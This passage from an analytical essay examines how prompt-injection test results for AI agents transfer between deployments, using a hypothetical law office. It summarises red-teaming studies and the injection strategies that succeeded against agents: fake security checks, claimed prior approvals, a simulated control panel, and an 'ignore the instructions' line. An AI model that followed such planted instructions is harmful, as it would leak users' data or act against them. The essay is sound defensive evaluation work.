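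The 13 unbroken scenarios aren't necessarily safe, either. With no successes in 200 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. In the public competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

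Which rate an office needs depends partly on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants one firm's client papers has to break that firm's system, so the scenario-level rate is more useful. A thief who would take anyone's papers can send the same email to 1,000 offices. Anthropic notes in its September card that the sender doesn't need to target anybody in particular. At an average rate of 0.56%, such a thief could expect five or six breaches, however much the failures cluster, and each office would see only one suspicious message.

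### When the attacker improves

All this arithmetic takes the attacker as given. Several groups have kept the system the same and improved the attacks instead.

#### Twelve defences

Researchers usually test a new defence on attacks that already exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

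One of their methods was an automated search. A language model suggested changes to the attack text, software tried each version on the target and scored the result, and the search built on the more successful versions. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Prompt sandwiching shows why a fixed test can mislead. This defence repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on that request. (A similar reminder reduced attacks through tool output in the banking test by Sakib and colleagues.) On a standard list of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%. The search raised it above 95%, often with text that presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the request doesn't help if the model treats the harmful action as part of it. In one case,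 the text said that a security check required the agent to invite a new member to a Slack workspace before it could continue.

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user. The search reached a success rate of 76% without information about how MELON worked. With the design, it reached 95%, using text that told the model to ignore the instructions when only summarising a file.

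On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. More attacks were therefore possible than the automated search found, but comparing one program with hundreds of people doesn't show that a typical person is better than the software.

The researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, and the researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But none of the defences held, so nobody could have predicted from the original near-zero rates which ones would.

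#### Attacks written for one model

CAISI reached a similar result with one model and no added defence. The strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers (testers who play the attacker) from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, using some of the office tasks in AgentDojo. On office tasks they had set aside, their best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model had looked much safer than its predecessor when CAISI compared the two on attacks developed before the newer model existed.

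#### Injections found on real websites

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took most of their starting injections from those a commercial browser agent had encountered on real websites, and about one in six from an earlier benchmark. They kept each injection's wording, rebuilt the page around it to remove private information, and gave the page to seven AI agents with an ordinary task. If the injection failed, one model examined what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. They repeated this for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

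| Share of tasks broken | Injection as found | Within 64 attempts | Goal: a false answer | Goal: a change to files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
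| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

(The last two columns split the results within 64 attempts by the attacker's goal.)

The first column would have misled a buyer. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look about equally safe there, with five and six broken tasks. After the attackers adapted, Kimi K2 had the highest rate of the seven models, and Sonnet 5, which had started in the middle, had the lowest.

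Some of the increase could come from having more attempts. If the original injections had the same chance of succeeding each time, 64 attempts would break at most 27% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Kimi K2. The actual rates were 65% and 95%, so rewriting must have made a large difference. For Sonnet 5, the upper limit is 73%, well above the actual 31%, so repetition alone could in principle explain that increase.

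Chen and colleagues also asked models to classify pages as safe or unsafe, and compared the answers with the same models' behaviour when they processed those pages during a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. A pool that contains only results on recognising attacks is therefore poor evidence that an agent will resist them.

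#### The stronger coding attacker

The September card contains the most direct comparison for current commercial models. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade, the automated attacker it had been using, for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts on each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the success rate per attempt with thinking on, and the number of scenarios broken. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's probes for injected instructions added.

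| | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 had a lower rate than both Fable models against the earlier attacker but a higher rate than both against the stronger one. If twelve offices had repeated the earlier test and each found a rate near 2.68%, the prediction interval for a thirteenth office would have been narrow and far below 90.93%. The interval accounts for differences between offices but not for a change of attacker.

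As with the earlier attacker, some requests fell back to Opus 4.8, so the 2.68% doesn't measure Opus 5 alone, though the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. With Fable 5.1, every success came through Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826, and none of those attacks worked. The classifier again chose which requests Fable 5.1 answered, but this result is more impressive than the earlier one from 369 requests because it covers more requests and stronger attacks.

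Results from the stronger attacker would also change which settings an office chooses. Sonnet 5 did slightly better against the earlier attacker with thinking off (0.15%) than with it on (0.3%), but turning thinking off against the stronger attacker roughly doubled the rate, from 19.47% to 40.30%.

The probes reduced the attempt-level rate for Opus 5 to a fifth, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. Stopping four attacks in five helps a lot against an attacker who can try only once, but at a success rate of 18% per attempt, someone with 200 attempts will almost certainly get through. According to VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the breach rate for Opus 4.6 on computer use after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

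Even a fixed list of attacks can become harder when its owner updates it. Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks between July and September, and the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The September test also included fallback, but fallback made no attack on this benchmark more likely to succeed against the two Fable models, so the new attacks are the more likely cause. Pooling results from the two versions without recording the version of each would make Opus 5 seem to have got worse.

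### How realistic the strong attacker is

Anthropic calls the test a "highly permissive threat model", useful for finding weaknesses, and doesn't regard 90.93% as a forecast. It intends to make the test the main coding benchmark. Shade had trained on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target's setup, as Anthropic argued in July. Each failed attempt also increases the chance that somebody notices the attack.

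Detection can matter a great deal. Suppose the thirteenth office notices one failed attack in 20 and then blocks the sender. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the office notices a failure with probability d, the sender's chance of succeeding before that happens is:

p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With d = 5% and p = 0.56%, the sender has about a 10% chance of succeeding before being caught. With unlimited attempts and no monitoring, the sender would eventually succeed. The chance rises to 82% with p = 18.21%, the rate for Opus 5 with probes on, and to over 99% with p = 90.93%. Monitoring for failed attempts therefore helps mainly against attackers who need many tries.

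An attacker may also be able to practise elsewhere. If the office uses a common product, the attacker can buy it, test attacks on it and send the office only the attack that worked. The office then sees no failed attempts. This weakness exists because many organisations use the same model, which also makes pooling attractive.

The sender's copy won't have the office's instructions, tools or files, which helps the defender. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that mentioning details of the user's task made injections up to nearly six times as effective. But attackers can succeed without full information. Shade trained on older Claude models before it attacked the newer ones, and attackers reached a 76% success rate against the MELON defense before they knew how it worked.

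BrowseSafe++ is the best evidence here of what attackers are actually trying, because most of its injections come from real websites. Before adaptation, the injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, which supports Anthropic's view that a typical attack today is much weaker than Shade. Real attacks may be stronger, however, because the injections from real websites came only from pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, and such a filter is most likely to miss cleverly disguised injections.

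For the thirteenth office, the low rates are a reasonable starting point for injections that don't target it specifically. They don't apply to an opponent in a large lawsuit, who might pay for weeks of preparation to get a single file. An office that doesn't know which of these threats it faces has no basis for choosing between 2.68% and 90.93%.

### Attacks that work in more than one place

Success rates change with the attacker, but an attack that works in one setting often works in another. The important question for a pool of results on one model is whether an attack also works in another deployment of that model. CAISI wrote attacks for office tasks, then tried them in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments. They succeeded there too, so the attackers hadn't needed to know which environment they would face.

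In the public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They had to make the agent do something harmful, such as hiding an urgent email from its user, and in nearly all the scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of it. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they needed to cause, so they had more information than most real attackers. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

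Dziemian and colleagues then searched the successful attacks for nearly identical texts. The largest group had 63 texts, all from one participant, who told the model it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. Together, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A dozen separate testing programmes might each have missed the weakness this participant found.

The three most successful attack strategies, however, mostly differed between coding agents, agents with other tools, and computer-use agents. Only one strategy made the top three in more than one of these categories. An office with an email agent should therefore take a successful attack on another office's email agent more seriously than one on a coding tool.

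#### From one model to another

Attacks can also transfer between models, which matters when an office switches models or a product falls back to a substitute. Korgul and colleagues tested six models on 630 combinations of a task and an injection, using copies of well-known websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. The success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Injections that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that had worked on DeepSeek-R1.

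Part of this difference is simple arithmetic. About 80 injections worked on GPT-5, and about 71 of them also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those 71 make up 89% of the successes against GPT-5 but only 26% of the roughly 271 successes against DeepSeek-R1. A fairer comparison is with how often any injection works:

| Injections that had worked on | Worked on the other five models | Average rate on those five for all injections |
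|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1% | 21% |

An attack that succeeds against either model is more likely to succeed elsewhere, especially if it succeeded against the more robust one. The same pattern appeared in the competition, where the 44 replayed attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

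The seven agents in BrowseSafe++ also failed on many of the same tasks. Attacks succeeded against all seven on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%), compared with about 12% expected if the agents' failures had been unrelated. Sonnet 5, the most robust agent, failed on 314 tasks, and all six others also failed on about nine in ten of those. This overlap suggests that some tasks are hard to protect, whichever model does them. It doesn't show that one attack text works on all seven agents, because Chen and colleagues adapted the attacks separately for each agent.

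Successful attacks often fail to transfer. Some of the competition's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. When Nguyen and colleagues tried successful attacks on two commercial harnesses, only 22% worked again. But an attacker can resend an attack that works half the time and rewrite one that fails.

### A break counts for more than a clean record

Given these results, a successful attack at another office is strong evidence of a risk at a new one with a similar system, but a lack of successful attacks at the other offices is only weak evidence that the new one is safe.

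Suppose the managing partner thinks there is a 50% chance that a determined sender could get papers out of her system. She then learns that another office with a similar system ran a standard list of attacks and none of them worked. If such a list would miss a real weakness nine times in ten, the chance that her system has one falls only to 47%:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

Results from eleven more offices would barely change this if they all used the same list of attacks, because attacks that miss a weakness once will probably miss it again. But if testers good enough to miss only one weakness in ten found nothing, the chance of a weakness would fall to 9%. How much a clean record shows depends on the effort testers put in, and few public results describe that effort well enough for a reader to estimate how much they would have missed.

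Suppose instead that the other office reports an email that did get papers out. Even if the same text had only a 22% chance of working at the partner's office, as in the harness experiment, that would be far too high for client papers. She can also send the text to a test mailbox instead of relying on an estimate. If it fails there, that text is less of a worry, but a rewritten version might still work.

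Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They recommend that evaluators try as hard as they can to break a defence before treating failure to break it as encouraging.

An attack that succeeds in testing may not threaten a new deployment. An attack through a configuration file doesn't matter to an office whose agent never loads one, and an attack that needs permission to send email can't cause a leak if the agent lacks that permission. Comparisons between models can also hold when the attacker changes. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the coding test against both versions of Shade, so a buyer who chose it after the earlier test would have been right. But Opus 5 looked almost as good in July, at 0.56% to Sonnet 5's 0.31%, and by September the stronger attacker was succeeding against it in nine attempts out of ten.

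### Testing by application or by type of attack

If the same attacks work in many places, perhaps offices shouldn't organise their tests around applications. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, from the cloud-computing company Lambda, makes this case. Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley ran the AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition in which 22 teams each built one agent to attack and another to defend. In the final round, attackers won 1,433 of 17,585 contests across 21 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen.

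Lambda grouped the winning texts by how they tried to persuade the defender. Four groups contained 664 of the texts (46%) and together covered 14 scenarios. Texts in one of these groups claimed that somebody had already approved the request, and cited a memo or an approval code. This worked on an agent that checked expense claims and on another that reordered industrial supplies. Lambda argues that a company which tests these two agents separately, each with its own list, can mark both as tested without trying the approach that beats both.

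The change in rankings between the public and final rounds gives this some support. One team's attacker, which identified the scenario and then used a specialised method for it, fell by at least 13 places when the scenarios changed. Another team's attacker, which chose from a general set of techniques without trying to recognise the scenario, rose by at least 13 places. This is anecdotal evidence from two teams, but a list of attacks tuned to known applications could easily fail in the same way when a pool passes it on to a new application.

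Lambda's results also show the limits of the argument. Six of the ten groups each came mostly from one scenario, and the four general groups had no wins in seven scenarios. Testing only the general approaches would have missed weaknesses specific to one application. Lambda notes this and recommends adding application-specific tests while keeping the general ones.

All the agents in the competition ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, so the groups might partly reflect the kinds of persuasion that work on that model. In an early replay with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same groups dominated. The choice of attacking model mattered about as much as the choice of defending model.

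Differences in wording make it even harder to test an approach once and share the result. About 9% of the winning texts had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes differing by a single word. A pool can reasonably share "claim that someone has already approved it" as an approach worth trying, but not the finding that it failed, because the next wording might work. At the thirteenth office, the testers would need to try many versions of an email saying that a partner had already agreed to release the file, based on the names, case numbers and habits that a real sender could find out.

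## Which evidence to reuse and which tests to repeat

The thirteenth office can't rely on the twelve offices' results as a whole, and it can't afford to repeat every test. But "the system works" is several claims, and the managing partner can decide about each one separately:

1. State the claim, with its metric and threshold.
2. List the features of the deployment context that could change the result.
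3. Compare those features with the contexts in the pool.
4. Reuse the pooled result, reweight it, confirm it on a small local sample, or test afresh.

A deployer can reuse a result if every listed feature matches, or if an error would do little harm. Reweighting the pooled results is enough if only the mix of inputs differs and the pool has results for every type of input. Testing a local sample makes sense when the contexts look alike but nobody has checked whether they are, provided that ordinary documents would reveal any difference. A fresh test is needed if the pool lacks an important feature of the new deployment, or if somebody could gain from a failure and the pooled tests assumed a different attacker, channel or set of permissions.

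| Claim | Difference from the twelve offices | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| This model sorts much better than its rival | None likely to reverse a large gap | Reuse |
| A clerk can handle the documents marked "unclear" | More illegible scans | Reweight |
| At most 3% of ordinary attachments go in the wrong category | More photographs, a new instruction, other filing rules | Reweight, then confirm on 200 documents |
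| Replies to honest senders are correct | The model couldn't reply before | Test afresh with ordinary messages |
| No stranger can obtain client papers | New authors, channel, permission and motive | Limit permissions, then test afresh with attackers |

The office can use the local sample of 200 documents to check whether the pooled result applies, but the sample is too small to replace that result. If the reweighted prediction is a 2% error rate, the office should expect about four errors in the sample and might decide to investigate if it finds nine or more. It would find that many about 2% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and about 98% of the time if the true rate were 8%. The check would therefore almost certainly reveal a serious mismatch, but it would miss a true rate of 4% more often than not.

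Using only its own documents, the office would need about 1,600 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 3%, if the true rate were 2%. With the pool, a lawyer has about 1,400 fewer documents to sort, but the office must assume that a modest difference between offices would not matter much.

### Recording the context

The comparison in step 3 depends on what the earlier offices wrote down. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a process for deciding what to record before anyone chooses a metric. An organisation gathers documents and interviews the people who will use, oversee or be affected by the system. It then turns their concerns into named, observable properties and works out how the system might affect each one, producing a document called a Context Brief.

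In an invented example, a railway operator wants software to rank job applicants, with a chatbot that answers questions about them. Staff wonder whether the tool will save time or create rework, which becomes a question about productivity. They also worry about relying on it too much. According to the brief, recruiters are short of time and tend to trust the top-ranked candidates. The brief also lists what the operator still has to find out, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether anyone records it when they do. Tests of the model alone can't answer those questions, so somebody has to observe the recruiters at work.

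A brief for the thirteenth office would show that no clerk sees a message before the model does. The partner might then ask how long a wrongly sent file would go unnoticed, and she could measure this by staging a few mistakes. Briefs from other offices would also help her judge which offices resemble hers.

Nobody has yet shown that similar briefs lead to similar test results. Holmes and colleagues have not tried the process in a real deployment, and they warn that many organisations lack the skills or the up-to-date documents it needs. Their sample brief also has no entry for attackers, so an office that uses it should add its threat model.

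*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. Evaluators write down the claim first, then work out what evidence would support it. The paper identifies five ways the evidence can fail to match the claim, and all five could affect the law offices.

| Mismatch | What the contract must specify | Example from the law offices |
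|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability in question, and why the metric represents it | Sorting accuracy as evidence of safe replies |
| Exposure | How many opportunities there were for the event | "No leaks" from offices where the model couldn't send anything |
| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | Closed cases as evidence about live email |
| Capture | How events enter the record | One office checks all outgoing mail, another waits for complaints |
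| Governance | Who controls the data and the comparison | A vendor decides which offices' results to publish |

The idea comes from self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the car stopped driving itself. Each company chose its own routes and conditions, so a low disengagement count might mean a better car or easier roads. Raw crash counts are also hard to compare, because cars that drive further have more chances to crash.

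A study of Waymo's driverless cars avoided part of this problem by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers, but it required Waymo's own mileage data. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best data often has an interest in the result, and they suggest outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to the data. Pooled AI tests need the same protections because a vendor usually has the most complete logs.

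The contract is a conceptual proposal for comparing systems that are already in use, and its value for predicting a new deployment is untested.

### How engineers reuse evidence

Safety engineers have long reused evidence about components, subject to conditions. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a part without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier states its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker has to check them before relying on the supplier's evidence. For self-driving cars, engineers define an operational design domain, which covers the roads, places, weather and traffic they designed the system for. Lin and colleagues note that claims about conditions outside that domain need more evidence.

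The first Ariane 5 flight failed in 1996 because an assumption carried over from Ariane 4 no longer held. The guidance software reused code that had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the code to convert. The rocket broke up within a minute of launch. More test results from Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem.

Security certification is a closer precedent for testing against attackers. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying IT products, a certificate covers a particular version and configuration and rests on stated assumptions about the product's surroundings. Evaluators also look for weaknesses that an attacker of a stated strength could exploit. An attack success rate in a pool of evidence should be reported with the same information.

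Neither precedent fully applies to language models. A carmaker can measure the voltage and temperature that a part will face, but nobody can list every feature of a text that might change a model's behaviour. A matching list of assumptions is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a brake controller, so the office should still confirm the result locally.

### Changes that call for new attack tests

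A context also changes after the first test. An office should repeat its attack tests after any of six kinds of change, even if ordinary accuracy stays the same.

| Change | Example at the thirteenth office | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New author of inputs | Strangers choose what the model reads | Attacks that use what those strangers know |
| New channel | The model starts reading a shared folder | The same attacks through the folder |
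| New permission | The model can send documents | Each harm that sending makes possible |
| New reader of outputs | Summaries go straight to clients or into another program | False details that a lawyer used to catch |
| New configuration | The model, instruction, safeguards or a default setting changes | The complete system |
| New attacker motive | The office takes on a large lawsuit | A stronger attacker with more attempts |

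A change in who or what reads the output is easy to overlook because the model behaves as before. A lawyer who reads a summary next to the original lease may notice a false date, but a calendar program that receives the same summary will set the wrong deadline. A new motive to obtain a file is even harder to notice, since nothing in the software changes when the office accepts a client whose opponents would pay for it.

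Some changes require repeating only some of the tests. If the model gains access to a shared folder, the office can start by testing attacks through that folder. More mail of the same kind from the same senders requires only the usual sampling.

Outside the office, a vendor can change a default or send requests to a substitute model, and attackers can improve while the system stays the same. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from. The office could run a small fixed set of documents and attacks every week to detect changes in the system's behaviour. A stable result would show only that the system still handles those items as before, so new attacks would require new tests.

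### Evidence about safeguards

Evidence about safeguards seems well suited to pooling because a vendor can run the same safeguards for thousands of customers. In Anthropic's strongest set, called auto mode, probes flag text in tool results that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier then blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

Auto mode gave similar protection to very different models in Anthropic's July browser test. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and broke 71 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, they broke none. Opus 4.8 went from 81 broken scenarios to one, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 went to zero. In September, Anthropic repeated the test with 110 scenarios and four models. Only one attack succeeded with auto mode on, after the request had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

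An office that uses the same Anthropic product in a browser could reasonably expect similar protection against similar attacks. But by the rule of three, zero broken scenarios out of 129 is still compatible with a true break rate of up to 2.3%. The September test also reused older attacks, so it doesn't show how well auto mode would work against someone who kept revising an attack to get past it.

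The probes alone were less consistent. Against the stronger coding attacker, which had trained on the test scenarios, they reduced the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. The next table shows the share of successful attempts that the probes eliminated in Anthropic's September tests with thinking on.

| Reduction in successful attempts | Earlier coding attacker | Stronger coding attacker | Computer use |
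|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 85% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 78% | 77% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 75% | 61% | 23% |
| Sonnet 5 | 70% | 19% | 35% |

(The two zeros mean little, because attackers succeeded only five times against Opus 5 and twice against Fable 5.1 on computer use, with or without probes.)

The probes lowered the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 15.76%. A buyer might have expected 3.9%, because the probes let through a fifth of that attacker's successes against Opus 5. The probes also changed the best choice of model from Sonnet 5, which had the lowest rate of the four without them, to Fable 5.1, which had the lowest with them, at 12.80%.

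One possible reason is that the model and the probes stop the same attacks. Sonnet 5 stopped about four in five attempts by itself, and the ones that got past it may have looked the least like instructions. Another is that the probes may depend on the model to act. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a probe that finds suspicious text adds a warning for the model to read, and models may differ in how they respond to it.

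Instructions that act as safeguards can also lose their effect when the model changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests in which agents worked in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI measured how often the agents caused harm that the user hadn't intended, such as an unauthorised purchase, with and without a policy telling them when to ask for approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate was already low without the policy, so a pooled estimate that the policy halves the risk would be wrong for the newer model. The tests measured mistakes rather than responses to planted instructions, on which the policy could have a different effect.

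#### A commissioned test with no successful attacks

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

Without any safeguards, however, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to stop, and its zero result is mainly evidence that the models resisted this set of attacks. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models in the results.

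In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the commissioned result. Later that month, a security researcher broke the product with a different kind of attack (Willison, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026). The commissioned result can still be correct for the attacks it covered. A pool should store it as "no successes with these 72 scenarios", together with the versions and the source of the attacks. If it were stored as "Attack success rate: 0%", a newcomer might apply it to attacks that nobody tried.

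#### Safeguards the office may not have

A product's result may also include protection that a customer's own software lacks. VentureBeat warned buyers in spring 2026 that Anthropic's low browser rates came from products with all their safeguards on, and that the model had none of these safeguards on the API. If the thirteenth office builds its own email agent on the API, the 29.7% result for Mythos 5 is closer to its situation than the zero result, although the 29.7% comes from browser tests rather than email.

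The version of the safeguards matters too. For browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 0.5% in May and Anthropic gives 0.08% in July. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% both times, so the safeguards or their settings probably changed.

### Why permission limits carry over better

An attacker can look for an attack that a detector won't recognise. A limit on permissions doesn't depend on recognising the attack. For example, a mail server can refuse every address that isn't on an approved list, however persuasive the attacker's message was. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes these "deterministic" controls from "probabilistic" ones such as classifiers and recommends that agents not rely on detection alone.

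The difference grows with repeated attempts. If a detector and a model together let through 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the system can't send a file to the attacker's address, the chance of success by that route stays at zero however many attempts the attacker makes.

The Forum explains the idea with an email agent. A stranger can steal data from it only because it reads untrusted messages, can see private data and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the attack. The owner could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, restrict which messages it can see, or allow it to write only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. A law office, for example, can't ignore strangers, because some are new clients.

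The twelve offices could tell the thirteenth that an approved list works, and she could reuse the design. She would still have to check that her office had set it up correctly. The Forum makes a similar point about standards for connecting agents to tools, whose security depends on how carefully people implement them. At the thirteenth office, the partner should check several assumptions:

- Software enforces the list. A sentence in the model's instructions is not a permission limit.
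- Every way out is covered, including web access, shared folders and calendar invitations.
- Neither the model nor a sender can add an address. If the model copies contact details from incoming mail into the case file, and the list comes from the case file, a stranger can get onto the list by writing in.
- The agent has no passwords or keys that would let it bypass the list.
- The people on the list may receive the particular document.

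A tester can check most of these in an afternoon by trying to send a harmless file by each route. The result should hold for both honest and hostile messages until somebody changes the software or the list. An afternoon of testing would not establish a detector's failure rate against a determined attacker. Willison similarly recommends running coding agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and without valuable credentials.

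#### When the limit is a person

Requiring a clerk to approve each email works as a permission limit only if the clerk notices what is wrong. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of the approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

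The testers were not working on their own projects, so a clerk who knows the clients might do better. The comparison also came from the vendor of auto mode. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason not to assume that the clerk's approval will catch mistakes. The office can measure how often she catches a wrong attachment by occasionally adding a fake email with one to her queue. She is also less likely to start approving emails out of habit if she sees only the few that contain client papers.

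### What developers disclose

An office that wants to compare models has to combine results from several developers, which are hard to put on one scale. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that four developers had published. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four surfaces. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google claimed better resistance in its launch materials for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Meta tested its protective software on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, but that result describes the software more than any one model.

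OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because recent models did too well on it for the results to be useful. It now reports tests with its own automated attacker and with Gray Swan's benchmark. These results are more informative, but the change means that pooled evidence can't be used to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 on connectors.

Even for a single model, published figures vary widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. The Astra card reports the same result as a "defender success rate" of 96.23%. Other tests of Sol gave very different figures.

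| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Published by | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker | OpenAI | Successful attempts | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 1,130 attacks | Anthropic, July | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 1,810 attacks | OpenAI, September | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's Codex agent with full access | Anthropic, August | Successful attempts | 19.03% |
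| Trajectory Labs, Codex with automatic review | Anthropic, August | Successful attempts | 5.83% |

All five rates could be correct, but their average would not describe any deployment because it would mix different attackers, numbers of attempts and safeguards. The last figure may have been out of date when it appeared, since Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review the week before.

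Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common scale. In September, attackers had a 1.0% chance of breaking Anthropic's Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts and an 8.5% chance of breaking GPT-6 Astra. The sets of attacks were almost the same size, 1,804 and 1,810. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that target prompt injection, whereas OpenAI describes the version of Astra in its test as having safeguards enabled. If anything, that should have favoured Astra, so the difference is probably real for these attacks. The results don't show how either model would do against an attacker who adapts.

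Uneven disclosure can also make a developer that tests against a strong attacker and publishes the result look worse than one that tests known attacks or publishes nothing. VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's 31.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8 was the most useful figure in its comparison for this reason. A pool should mark a missing result as "untested" and never fill it with the average of other developers' published results. VentureBeat also advises buyers to ask each vendor for rates by surface, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker.

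### Who can afford the tests

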